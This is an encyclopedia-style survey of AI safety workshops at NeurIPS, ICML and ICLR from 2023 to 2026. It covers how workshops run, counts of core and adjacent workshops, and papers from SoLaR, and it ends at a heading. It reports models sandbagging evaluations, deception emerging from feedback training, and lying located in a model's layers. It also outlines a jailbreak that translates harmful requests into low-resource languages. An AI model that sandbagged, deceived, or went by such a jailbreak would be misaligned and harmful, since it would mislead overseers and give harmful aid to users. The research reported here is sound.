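# Language-model alignment and safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2025

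## What is a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and what safety workshops existed before 2023?

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three largest general conferences in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) dates from 1987 and meets around the start of December. ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) meets in July, and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) meets in spring. Machine-learning researchers publish their main results at conferences more than in journals, so a paper at one of the three counts for about as much as a good journal article in other fields. Each conference ends with one or two days of workshops, which are one-day events on narrower subjects. Between 2023 and 2025, the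 number of workshops on the safety and alignment of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, grew from a few a year to many.

### How a workshop day runs

The conferences leave most of the work to volunteers. Teams of researchers submit short proposals months ahead, and workshop chairs appointed by the conference choose among them. Each successful team then finds speakers, collects papers and runs its own day. NeurIPS 2022 scheduled 48 workshops over two days in New Orleans and another 15 for an online day a week later (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*), so more than twenty ran at the same time in New Orleans.

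The NeurIPS 2022 workshop on Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML) took place online but had a fairly ordinary timetable. After opening remarks at 8:45, Aleksander Mądry gave a half-hour invited talk. Two fifteen-minute contributed talks followed, in which authors presented papers they had submitted to the workshop. Another invited talk, a ten-minute coffee break and fifty minutes of posters came next. In a poster session, each author summarizes a paper on one large sheet and discusses it with whoever stops to look. Most workshops also hold a panel, where several speakers take questions together.

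The conferences want workshops to include more than lectures. Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023), in *NeurIPS 2023 Call for Post-Conference Workshops*, described workshops as "an informal, dynamic venue for in-person discussion of work in progress". They asked for seven to nine hours of sessions with considerable free time in between, and for proposals that would "attract a medium-sized audience", because they wanted lively debate. The 2022 chairs had used the same phrase about the audience. The 2025 ICML chairs wrote in their call that they wanted topics to "lean more towards exploring new ideas, open problems, and interdisciplinary areas" than the main conference does. The ICLR chairs still say in their 2027 call that "good workshops should include some form of community building".

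In their *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023*, Lin and colleagues complained that some past proposals listed a dozen or more invited speakers, which left little time for discussion. They also barred organizers from giving talks at their own workshops, though organizers could give a brief introduction or moderate a panel.

### Workshop papers

Most workshops put out their own call for papers and ask for shorter papers than the conference does. The TSRML organizers recommended at most six pages, excluding references and appendices, but did not strictly enforce the limit. According to the NeurIPS programme, another 2022 workshop, on machine learning for tables, took anything from a one-page abstract to a regular paper of six or more pages. Authors usually submit through OpenReview, a website that also handles reviews. The organizers recruit reviewers, who often read the papers without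 knowing who wrote them. Lin and colleagues told organizers to plan for three reviews per paper and at most three papers per reviewer.

Three reviews is close to what a main-conference paper gets. The main conferences, however, also have written replies from authors and a layer of senior reviewers, and they reject most submissions. Workshops usually have a lower standard for acceptance. A more important difference is that workshop papers are normally non-archival, meaning that they do not appear in formal proceedings and the authors can still submit the work to a conference or journal. A researcher can present a half-finished experiment in December, revise it using the comments and submit the full paper to ICML a few weeks later. Work is not supposed to move from conferences to workshops, and the NeurIPS 2023 chairs did not want workshops to present work already published at other machine-learning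 conferences or papers from the main NeurIPS programme. Non-archival papers are still public, and ICLR now requires organizers to post every accepted paper on OpenReview.

Workshops also present work sooner after submission than the main conference does. *NeurIPS 2022 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) suggested 22 September as the date for submitting workshop papers and required decisions by 20 October, so authors could present their work about ten weeks after submitting it. Main-conference papers had been submitted in May. In *NeurIPS Safety and ChatGPT*, a newsletter instalment written at the conference, Esben remarked that the main papers were "all a year old by now" and that the latest work would come out once the workshops started. That somewhat overstates the delay. One of the posters Esben had just seen was on InstructGPT, OpenAI's method for tuning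 a language model on human feedback, which the company had made public early that year.

A workshop also brings members of a new subfield together for a day. They work in different universities and companies and may know each other only from papers. Students find collaborators and get comments from people whose work they cite. If enough people come, someone proposes the workshop again for the following year.

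### Four terms

Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend and in keeping with their values. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes an example from a paper by David Krueger and colleagues. A household robot must predict whether its owner will want coffee. It can make the prediction easier by waking the owner early in the morning, which raises its score but is not something the owner asked for.

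Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. According to the newsletter *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* (2022), hundreds of users had found ways around the behaviour OpenAI had trained into ChatGPT by its second week. Some got advice on illegal acts by having it pretend or joke. A red team tries the same tricks before release so that the developer can fix the failures it finds.

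Pluralistic alignment is alignment that reflects the differing values of many people instead of one averaged preference. Developers commonly tune a language model by pooling ratings from many people and fitting one preference to all of them, which tends to erase minority views. In 2022 a DeepMind team instead trained a language model to take in a group's conflicting opinions and write a text the group could agree on. A developer could also build a model that adapts its answers to the values of the person using it.

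An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using tools or websites, to reach a goal. Someone might tell an agent to book the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday, and it would open the booking site, compare fares and pay. A mistake could therefore mean a wrong purchase, not just a wrong sentence as with a chatbot. The word is older than language models, and in 2022 it still usually referred to other kinds of systems. The organizers of a NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy "embodied" AI that year, for example, used it for self-driving cars and robots.

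### Safety workshops up to 2022

Safety was a workshop subject well before language models dominated the field. In 2016 the organizers of NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, with self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants in mind, asked when a system that has performed well in the past will continue to do so. ICLR first hosted workshops on set topics in 2019, and Krakovna co-organized one of them, Safe ML, partly to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 people came. Of its 35 accepted papers, 14 dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. Only five dealt with long-term safety or alignment. Four of those studied agents that learn by trial and error from a reward signal, mostly in simple simulated worlds, and the fifth proposed a market for AI regulation. In 2021 ICLR's *Robust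 and reliable machine learning in the real world* again focused on how systems behave when their inputs change.

By 2022, language models had begun to appear at these workshops, but mostly as a minor topic. The organizers of ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* opened their description with foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. They named GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and listed misuse among the concerns. But only three of the 28 posters were about language models, one on adversarial text that survives translation and two on getting models to explain their predictions. Most of the others covered fairness in lending or hiring, privacy and the robustness of classifiers. Five of the same organizers also ran TSRML at NeurIPS that December, and its description did not mention language models.

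The clearest forerunner of the later workshops was the NeurIPS 2022 Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, which took place online on 9 December. Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini organized it. They divided the subject into four areas, which they set out in the NeurIPS programme:

- robustness, or reliability against adversaries and in highly unusual situations;
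- monitoring, or detecting misuse, anomalies and functions that nobody intended a model to have;
- alignment, which they described as building models that "represent and safely optimize difficult-to-specify human values";
- systemic safety, or using machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks.

The scheme follows *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research roadmap published partly in response to the new large-scale models. In their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), the organizers said the workshop was, to their knowledge, the first at a top machine-learning conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks", that is, risks to humanity's existence. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained well how their work bore on those risks. They posted the announcement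 on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about such risks write, and explained what an academic workshop is, evidently hoping for papers from people who had never submitted to one.

Even at this workshop, language models were a minority interest, and the organizers did not mention them in the official description. Newsletter writers who covered the workshop picked out fifteen papers, of which only two were plainly about language models. One was on fooling models that detect malware, and the other traced how a model identifies which person a sentence refers to. Their favourites are only a rough guide to the whole programme, but the writers had good reason to notice work on models like ChatGPT. The language workshops elsewhere at NeurIPS that year covered topics such as efficiency, transfer learning and reinforcement learning, and no title on the chairs' preliminary list named both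 language models and safety. Some safety work on language models did appear in workshops on other subjects. At ICML, at least two of the 261 workshop papers in ML Anthology's *ICMLW 2022* studied how language models memorize or leak private data.

There was also no safety workshop of this kind to attend in person. Researchers in New Orleans who wanted to meet others working on AI safety could go to a social event at NeurIPS (2022) in the convention centre, or to the *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022), an independent gathering held nearby on the Monday of the conference week.

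OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days before the first NeurIPS workshops and nine days before the one on machine-learning safety. It had over a million users within five days. The papers for the 2022 workshops had been finished weeks earlier, so they show what the field was doing before ChatGPT. Proposals for NeurIPS 2023 workshops were due on 31 May, six months after the release. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*, Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023) reported "many strong proposals surrounding large language models". The workshops they accepted included Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research.

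## How many safety workshops were there each year?

In 2023, two of the 114 workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR were mainly about the safety of language models or similar systems. In 2024, eleven of 106 were. In 2025, the number stayed level at ICML and ICLR, and the figure for NeurIPS is incomplete. These counts depend on what qualifies as a safety workshop, and a fair number of workshops are borderline.

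### The counting rule

A core safety workshop is one whose title or official description makes its main subject the safety, alignment or misuse of language models, other generative models (which produce text, images or other content) or agents. Organizers often avoid the word "safety", so "responsible", "trustworthy" and "secure" count as safety words when they apply to these systems. Otherwise, the definition would wrongly exclude Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research.

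A workshop counts as adjacent if it covered a related subject, such as interpretability, evaluation, fairness, privacy, regulation or adversarial robustness, and also accepted safety papers. Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally and why it gives the answers it does. A workshop is also adjacent if safety, trust or responsible use was one of its two or three main aims.

Workshops on how models cope with ordinary changes in their data count as neither, and the same goes for workshops on evaluation that only measures performance. Workshops on training methods such as instruction tuning and learning from human preferences are also excluded, although alignment researchers use these methods all the time. The count includes online workshops but not tutorials, social events or affinity workshops, which are gatherings for groups such as Black or Latin American researchers.

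ICML publishes a description of each workshop in its programme, but NeurIPS and ICLR mostly announced only titles, so the decisions for those two conferences are based largely on titles. The adjacent column is based on workshops' subjects, without a check of every workshop's papers, and is much less certain than the other column. Another reader could easily move two or three workshops a year into or out of it.

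| Conference | Year | All workshops | Core | Adjacent | Core as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2023 | 58 | 1 | 7 | 2% |
| NeurIPS | 2024 | 56 | 6 | 9 | 11% |
| NeurIPS (Mexico City only) | 2025 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 13% |
| ICML | 2023 | 30 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| ICML | 2024 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 10% |
| ICML | 2025 | 33 | 3 | 5 | 9% |
| ICLR | 2023 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 4% |
| ICLR | 2024 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
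| ICLR | 2025 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 5% |

NeurIPS met in two cities in 2025, and the row for that year covers only the smaller site, Mexico City. It leaves out the San Diego workshops, which made up most of the programme, so it isn't comparable with the two rows above it. One core workshop out of eight is also too small a sample to judge the trend.

### NeurIPS, title by title

Lin and colleagues listed 58 workshops for 2023. Only one is clearly core: Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, usually shortened to SoLaR.

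The hardest workshop to classify that year is Multi-Agent Security: Risks and Opportunities. Security and agents both count as safety under the rule. But the title does not mention AI or language models, and research on "multi-agent" systems has long dealt with game-playing programs, robots and traders in markets, so it is classed as adjacent here. Counting it as core would make the core total two out of 58.

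AI meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology is also adjacent. Its subject, computational ethics, bears on which values a system should follow, but it is wider than the alignment of any particular kind of model. The other five adjacent workshops were easier to place:

- Backdoors in Deep Learning, on hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model
- XAI in Action, on explaining what models do
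- Regulatable ML, on the gap between research and regulation
- Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time
- Attributing Model Behavior at Scale, on tracing a model's behaviour to its causes, such as its training data

The count excludes the 2023 workshop on instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow instructions. Instruction tuning is alignment in a loose sense, since it makes models do what people ask, but including every method that makes models more obedient would class much of the language-model programme as safety work. The count also excludes the workshops on distribution shift and on the robustness of foundation models given few or no examples, because they concern reliability in general.

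The following year's list, which Salim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, published, has 56 titles. Six are core:

- Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, in its second edition
- Red Teaming GenAI: What Can We Learn from Adversaries?
- Pluralistic Alignment
- Safe Generative AI
- Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents
- Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models

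The last is the most arguable, because a workshop on building multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, could be mostly about engineering. But its title begins with "Responsibly", which is used in the same way as "socially responsible" in SoLaR's title. Excluding the workshop would leave five.

Four of the nine adjacent workshops continued subjects from the year before: Regulatable ML, Attributing Model Behavior at Scale, a workshop on algorithmic fairness, and Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future. New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning had moved from ICML. Foundation Model Interventions was about changing a model's behaviour by acting on its internal workings, a subject close to interpretability. Two medical workshops count as adjacent because trust, security or policy compliance featured prominently in their titles.

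Evaluating Evaluations, the ninth, came closest to being core because it covered how to measure the broader impacts of generative AI, which include harms. But its main subject was the quality of the measurements, so it counts as adjacent.

NeurIPS (2025) announced and described eight workshops for Mexico City in 2025. The core one is Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, whose organizers listed harms including discrimination, misinformation and privacy violations. A workshop on embodied and safety-assured robotic systems was wholly about safety, but it is adjacent because its examples in the NeurIPS programme are robots, self-driving vehicles and robotic arms, which belong to an older field with its own problems, such as sensors and collisions. A workshop on getting language models to play human personas is also adjacent, because responsible practice was only one of its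 three aims.

### ICML

ICML 2023 listed 30 workshops, none of them clearly core. ChatGPT had been out for eight months when they met, but organizers had submitted their proposals early in the year. Several workshop descriptions mentioned ChatGPT but did not make its safety the subject.

Three of the 2023 workshops were borderline cases. Challenges in Deployable Generative AI prioritized multimodal capabilities, human evaluation, and a group of features needed for deployment (safety, interpretability, robustness, ethics, fairness and privacy), and its organizers were thinking mainly of medicine and biology. A workshop on chatbots had "trustworthy" in its title as the first of five desired qualities, but its organizers mostly wanted assistants that could do more. Generative AI and Law dealt chiefly with copyright, but also covered privacy and liability for dangerous or manipulative outputs.

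The other three workshops that year, all on topics adjacent to safety, were New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, one on interpretable machine learning in healthcare, and one on formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model will behave within set limits.

In 2024 ICML's programme again had 30 entries, three of them core. The Next Generation of AI Safety covered the risks of new uses of AI, including agents and personal companions. Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment questioned the assumptions developers make when they learn from human ratings, for example that people are rational or all want the same thing. The third was on trustworthy multimodal foundation models and AI agents (TiFA). Two entries have no description, so the true number of core workshops could be slightly higher.

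The borderline case is a workshop on "agentic markets", in which AI agents buy and sell. Its organizers called the cooperation and safety of such agents a necessity, but its subject was the design of markets and incentives, so it is classed as adjacent. The adjacent group also includes the second Generative AI and Law workshop; one on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a trained network to find the procedures it has learned); one on the effects of algorithmic decisions on society; and one on the theory of foundation models, which had responsible AI as one of three focuses.

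The 2025 programme had 33 workshops, again including three core ones, only two of which are recognizable from their titles. The second edition of the human-feedback workshop met on 18 July, according to Kleine Buening (2025), in *[CfP] ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*. The 2nd Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models met the next day. Its first edition was at ICLR in 2024.

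The third is DIG-BUGS: Data in Generative Models (The Bad, the Ugly, and the Greats). It counts because the rule is based on descriptions as well as titles, and safety is the main subject of ICML's description, though the title alone could refer to cleaning datasets. The description starts from the idea that the safety and reliability of generative models depend on their training data, then covers privacy, bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training set.

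ICML's *Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* was the hardest workshop of 2025 to classify. Unlearning means removing something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The organizers wanted to remove harmful knowledge, which is a safety matter, but also copyrighted text and personal data, and they strongly emphasized the European "right to be forgotten". The workshop is therefore adjacent rather than core, because it focuses more on privacy and law. A reader who gives more weight to harmful knowledge would count it as core, which would make four core workshops in 2025.

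A workshop on memorization covered models that reproduce parts of their training data, so it is adjacent for the same reason. Actionable Interpretability and Technical AI Governance are adjacent by subject. The last of the five was on agents that operate a computer, and ICML's description listed safe deployment as one of its main questions, along with accuracy and the future of work.

### ICLR

*Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues) lists 21 in-person or hybrid workshops and five online ones. Four have to do with trust or attacks. One of these, Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models (RTML), only just counts as core. Its organizers wrote about the security, privacy, fairness and ethics of large pre-trained models, and warned about what could happen "in the wrong hands". Such models are foundation models, so leaving RTML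 out would be inconsistent with counting Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models as core a year later.

The TrustML Unlimited workshop was about how shortages of data and computing power affect fairness, privacy and robustness. It counts as adjacent because these topics concern machine learning in general. The other two adjacent workshops were both held online, one on trustworthy machine learning in healthcare and the other on backdoor attacks.

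ICLR 2024 had few workshops because its venue in Vienna had few rooms. *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*, by Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues, lists 20, two of them core. Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models counts as core because of its title, and Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models because ICLR's description calls for models that are "trustworthy, robust and aligned with human values". The only adjacent workshop was an online one on privacy regulation. How Far Are We From AGI?, about artificial general intelligence, counts as neither because its title is about capability, although safety researchers often ask that question.

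In 2025 ICLR doubled its programme to 40, and the core number stayed at two. The list from Sui, Alquier and colleagues, in *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, includes Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications and Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment. Two more came near:

- GenAI Watermarking was about marking generated text or images so that others can recognize them later. One important use is to catch fakes, but watermarking is a technique with other uses too, such as tracing ownership.
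- A workshop on uncertainty and hallucination, which is a model's habit of stating false things fluently, was about reliability more than harm.

The ICLR 2025 workshops on watermarking and hallucination are classed as adjacent, as are one on explainable AI for science and one on finance whose title listed "Responsible AI" as the last of three themes. Counting watermarking and hallucination as core would give ICLR 2025 four core workshops out of 40, the same share as in 2024.

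### Did the rise hold at all three conferences?

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of core safety workshops rose from one to six at NeurIPS, from none to three at ICML and from one to two at ICLR. NeurIPS accounted for five of the nine additional workshops and ICLR for only one. In 2024, core safety workshops made up about a tenth of the programme at each conference.

The borderline decisions make little difference to this result. The most generous count for 2023, which treats Multi-Agent Security and the ICML workshops on deployable generative AI and chatbots as core, gives five. A strict count for 2024, which excludes the two workshops other than SoLaR with "responsible" or "responsibly" in their titles, still gives nine.

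Growth stopped after 2024 at ICML and ICLR, the two conferences with complete counts. Together they had five core workshops in each of 2024 and 2025, while their total number of workshops rose from 50 to 73, so the core share fell from 10% to 7%. The 2025 count for NeurIPS is incomplete, and whether it followed the same pattern depends on the San Diego workshops.

The table has 19 core entries for the three years, covering 16 different workshops, because SoLaR, the human-feedback workshop and Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models each appear twice.

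The rise is much smaller when adjacent workshops are included. The three conferences had 16 adjacent workshops in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Core and adjacent workshops together went from 18 of 114 (16%) to 26 of 106 (25%). The number of workshops where a researcher could plausibly present safety work therefore rose by less than half, while the number about the safety of language models and similar systems rose more than fivefold. Fairness, interpretability and adversarial attacks had workshops before ChatGPT and continued to have them. Most of the workshops that were new in 2024 had the safety of generative models or agents in their titles. At ICML and ICLR in 2025, core and adjacent workshops made up 14 of 73 (19%), down slightly from 22% at those two conferences in 2024.

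### What a count by title misses

Searching the titles for "safe" or "alignment" would be simpler but less accurate. At NeurIPS 2024, it finds three of the six core workshops and misses SoLaR, Red Teaming GenAI and the workshop on multimodal models. At ICLR 2024, it finds only the First Workshop on Representational Alignment, which doesn't belong in the count. That workshop was about how similarly different systems, including brains, represent the same things, which has little to do with human intentions. The search misses the two workshops that do belong, on secure language models and responsible foundation models.

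A workshop's subject is also not always clear from its title, as with DIG-BUGS. Organizers had some reason to choose unusual titles. In its 2025 call for workshops, ICML gave "AI Safety" as an example of a topic that might interest many people but would not set a proposal apart, and advised applicants to find a narrower question.

The largest omission is safety papers at workshops on other subjects. For example, the 2025 Workshop on Actionable Interpretability at ICML accepted a paper by Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim on testing deception probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when the model is being deceptive. Detecting deception is a central topic in alignment research.

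The second workshop on technical AI governance, at ICML 2026, is a similar case. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists six papers at the workshop from one team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. One is about how governments may lose the option to regulate AI if they wait, and another is about whether training a model across many scattered sites would defeat attempts to govern AI by controlling computing power. The table's core column excludes such workshops.

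The count also gives a workshop with a few dozen people the same weight as one that fills a ballroom, and it leaves out other parts of the programme. For example, the 2025 programme in Mexico City included a tutorial on the science of trustworthy generative models, which is clearly safety teaching but is not in the table.

### The 2026 programmes

Under the same rule, eight of the 186 workshops in 2026 (4%) are core workshops. That is fewer than in 2024, though the programme is much larger.

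Two of ICLR's 40 workshops were on safety. Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond dealt with agents that make irreversible decisions in the real world. Principled Design for Trustworthy AI covered interpretability, robustness and safety, and its description mentions language models and agents. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists 44 workshops, including at least two on safety, Pluralistic Alignment and the second edition of Agents in the Wild.

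NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, to run from 11 to 13 December. Four are core:

- the third edition of Agents in the Wild
- Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems
- Foundations of Language Model Security
- Workshop on Child Safety in AI

The last title does not specify a kind of AI, but current worries about children are mostly about chatbots and generated images. None of the six core workshops from NeurIPS 2024 is on the 2026 list under its old name. Agents in the Wild has had a place at all three conferences within one year, so the eight core entries are six different workshops.

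By contrast, the number of adjacent workshops rose to about 30 in 2026, twice as many as in 2024. Core and adjacent workshops together make up about a fifth of the 2026 programme. Many of the new ones are about whether agents and evaluations are reliable. NeurIPS has Who Verifies the Agents?, Trustworthy AI Evaluation, and Can We Trust the Judge?, which is about the evaluation of language models. ICML had Failure Modes in Agentic AI, and ICLR had a workshop on agents that hallucinate.

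Several of these could reasonably be counted as core. A workshop on why agents fail is partly about harm and partly about ordinary debugging, and its title may not show how much of each it covers. If half a dozen such workshops were counted as core, the 2026 core total would pass that of 2024, though the core share would still be lower. The fall in the core number is therefore less certain than the rise between 2023 and 2024.

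The change in vocabulary is easier to establish. "Agent" or "agentic" appears in two of the 56 NeurIPS workshop titles for 2024 and 23 of the 102 for 2026. At ICLR, it appears in one of 40 titles in 2025 and seven of 40 in 2026. NeurIPS titles with some form of "trust" rose from two in 2024 to six in 2026. Those with some form of "evaluate" rose from two to four, only slightly faster than the programme grew.

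"Safe" and "align", or variants of them, appear in three NeurIPS titles for 2024 and four for 2026, so they are still in use but have not kept pace. Most of the agent workshops are not about safety. Of the 23 at NeurIPS 2026, one is core and three are adjacent, and the rest cover subjects such as biology, memory, small models and business software.

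## Which workshops covered language-model safety as a whole?

About half of the core workshops from 2023 to 2025 had a general remit. Their organizers took papers on almost anything that can go wrong with a language model, including leaked personal data, biased output and advice on making weapons. The rest, such as Pluralistic Alignment, each took up a single problem. Nine general workshops met between December 2023 and November 2025:

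| Workshop | Conference and city | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) | NeurIPS, New Orleans | 16 December 2023 |
| Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models | ICLR, Vienna | 11 May 2024 |
| Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models | ICLR, Vienna | 11 May 2024 |
| Next Generation of AI Safety | ICML, Vienna | 26 July 2024 |
| SoLaR, second edition | NeurIPS, Vancouver | 14 December 2024 |
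| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS, Vancouver | 15 December 2024 |
| Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications | ICLR, Singapore | 28 April 2025 |
| Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models, second edition | ICML, Vancouver | 19 July 2025 |
| Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM) | NeurIPS, Mexico City | 30 November 2025 |

The workshops' topic lists look similar. The organizers differed more in which researchers they hoped to attract and how much they worried about future AI systems.

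### SoLaR and its two communities

Most researchers who study harm from AI have belonged to one of two communities. The first, known as FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), studies the harm that AI systems do now, such as when a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men. The second, known as AI safety, grew out of the fear that more capable systems could escape human control or help someone cause a disaster. The same fear led to the 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety. Some FATE researchers regard talk of future catastrophe as a distraction from present injustice, and some safety researchers think FATE work misses the largest risks.

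NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) aimed to promote collaboration between the two communities, and between technical and policy researchers. The description of NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) was vaguer about this goal, referring to "a shared commitment to promoting fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety." It encouraged papers from philosophy, law and policy. The organizers also wanted researchers to address risks from the early stages of building a model.

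The first edition had six forty-minute invited talks. Diyi Yang spoke on language models as "cultural interlocutors", and Deborah Raji on evaluations that start from real-world harms. The economist Anton Korinek talked about economic disruption and alignment. Yejin Choi asked whether models can keep secrets and serve people with differing values. Andy Zou spoke on universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with many different requests its developer trained it to refuse. Owain Evans closed the day by asking whether models can reason without writing out their steps.

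Sara Hooker moderated an hour-long panel with David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman. The panel's only stated subject was socially responsible language modelling. The workshop set aside ninety minutes for posters. Three papers also had five-minute talks, one on a jailbreak, one on an expert-labelled dataset of subtly misogynistic text, and one on assistants that work out a group's unspoken norms.

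The organizers asked the 2024 panel whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing ever more capable, general-purpose models. The question suited a mixed audience because people from either community might answer no, for different reasons. The panelists were Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer and one of the best-known advocates of caution about advanced AI; Margaret Mitchell, a leading researcher in AI ethics; and Jeff Clune, who works on systems that keep learning and inventing without a fixed goal. Jakob Foerster, an organizer of the first edition, moderated.

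In SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024), they also split submissions into a technical track and a "sociotechnical" one, each with its own reviewers. The second was for policy proposals, conceptual work and qualitative studies, and the organizers told authors that papers suited to FAccT or AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, would fit there too. The separate reviewers probably helped such papers, since a machine-learning reviewer may well mark down a legal argument for having no experiments. The tracks divided papers by method and did not separate the two communities, so a benchmark for racial bias belonged in the technical track and a proposal for regulating dangerous models in the sociotechnical one. Both tracks had a five-page limit, and the organizers encouraged authors to add a statement on the social effects of their work.

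The 2024 programme on SoLaR's site has five invited talks, again of forty minutes:

- Been Kim on interpretability "for humanity"
- Zico Kolter on making language models robust against attack
- Rida Qadri on designing AI for a culturally rich world
- Peter Henderson on bringing machine learning and law into line
- Hannah Rose Kirk on two randomized trials inside the UK government, meant to build evidence on how advanced AI affects society

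Six accepted papers got ten-minute talks, up from three papers with five-minute talks in 2023. Four of the six were on technical safety: jailbreaks that use images, safety across languages, attacks on unlearning, and deception by models trained on user feedback. Only one was about fairness. The posters covered a wider range of topics. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, a behaviour called sandbagging. Other posters dealt with legal liability for agents, gender bias in interview answers, sharing AI's benefits between countries, and translation for Indonesian languages.

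Six of the twelve organizers served both years. Choi, a speaker in 2023, was one of the new organizers. SoLaR moved from NeurIPS to COLM, a conference on language models, for its third edition in October 2025, according to COLM's *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025* (2025).

### Three papers from the first SoLaR

Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach won the best-paper award in 2023 for an attack that takes almost no skill. They translated a standard set of harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and sent the translations to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 gave answers that would help a user towards the harmful goal for 79% of the requests, which matched or beat the best specialized jailbreaks of the time. The attack worked much less often in languages with more training data.

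They attributed this to safety training that covers languages unequally. They argued that thin training data had previously hurt mainly the people who speak the poorly covered languages, but now put every user at risk because anyone can use a free translation service. The result fitted SoLaR's aim especially well, since it showed that a familiar FATE complaint was also a gap in safety training.

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so the 79% is only of historical interest, but the problem has persisted. Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues gave one of the 2024 SoLaR talks on safety across languages. In April 2025, at ICLR's *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* workshop, Felix Friedrich and colleagues presented M-ALERT, a test that again exposed safety gaps between languages. At the same workshop, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues asked how useful a model's answers are after someone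 has jailbroken it. Their question matters for all such percentages, because a model that goes along with a request may still give a poor answer.

The second paper is about the inside of a model. James Campbell, Phillip Guo and Richard Ren wanted to know where lying happens in Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. They wrote prompts that told the model to lie, then searched its layers, the successive stages through which it processes text, in three ways:

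1. Probing, in which a small classifier looks for signs of lying in the model's activity.
2. Patching, in which the researchers copy activity from one run of the model into another to see which parts change the answer.
3. Concept erasure, in which they remove a particular kind of information from the activity and see what the model can no longer do.

All three pointed to the same five layers. The researchers then intervened on 46 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Changing these heads, fewer than 1% of those in the network, made the lying model answer honestly across four prompts and six splits of the data.

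The study is limited because the researchers told the model to lie, and a model that deceives for some reason of its own might do so differently. Marcus Williams and colleagues later came closer to that case at SoLaR 2024, showing that manipulation and deception can emerge when developers train a model on users' feedback, even if nobody asks for them. At ICML 2025's interpretability workshop, researchers presented deception probes, continuing the search for a detector.

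The third paper is on social harm. Zekun Wu, Sahan Bulathwela and Adriano Koshiyama collected 52,751 examples of text with stereotypes about gender, race, profession or religion, and used them to train a classifier that recognizes stereotypes in English. A single classifier for all the categories did better than separate yes-or-no classifiers for each one. The researchers also used several explanation tools to check that it was responding to relevant words and not to accidental patterns in the data. When they applied it to text from successive GPT models, they found less bias over time.

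Other results were less encouraging. At the same workshop, Xiangjue Dong and colleagues reported that larger models were not consistently fairer and that every model they tested showed explicit gender bias, implicit gender bias or both. Both findings can be true, since newer models differ from older ones in more than size. The results may also differ partly because of how bias was measured, since a stereotype classifier can only find the kinds of stereotype in its training examples. At SoLaR 2024, Wonje Jeung and colleagues presented a poster titled *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, and Wu and Koshiyama returned with HEARTS, another system for detecting stereotypes and explaining its decisions.

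### The other general workshops of 2024

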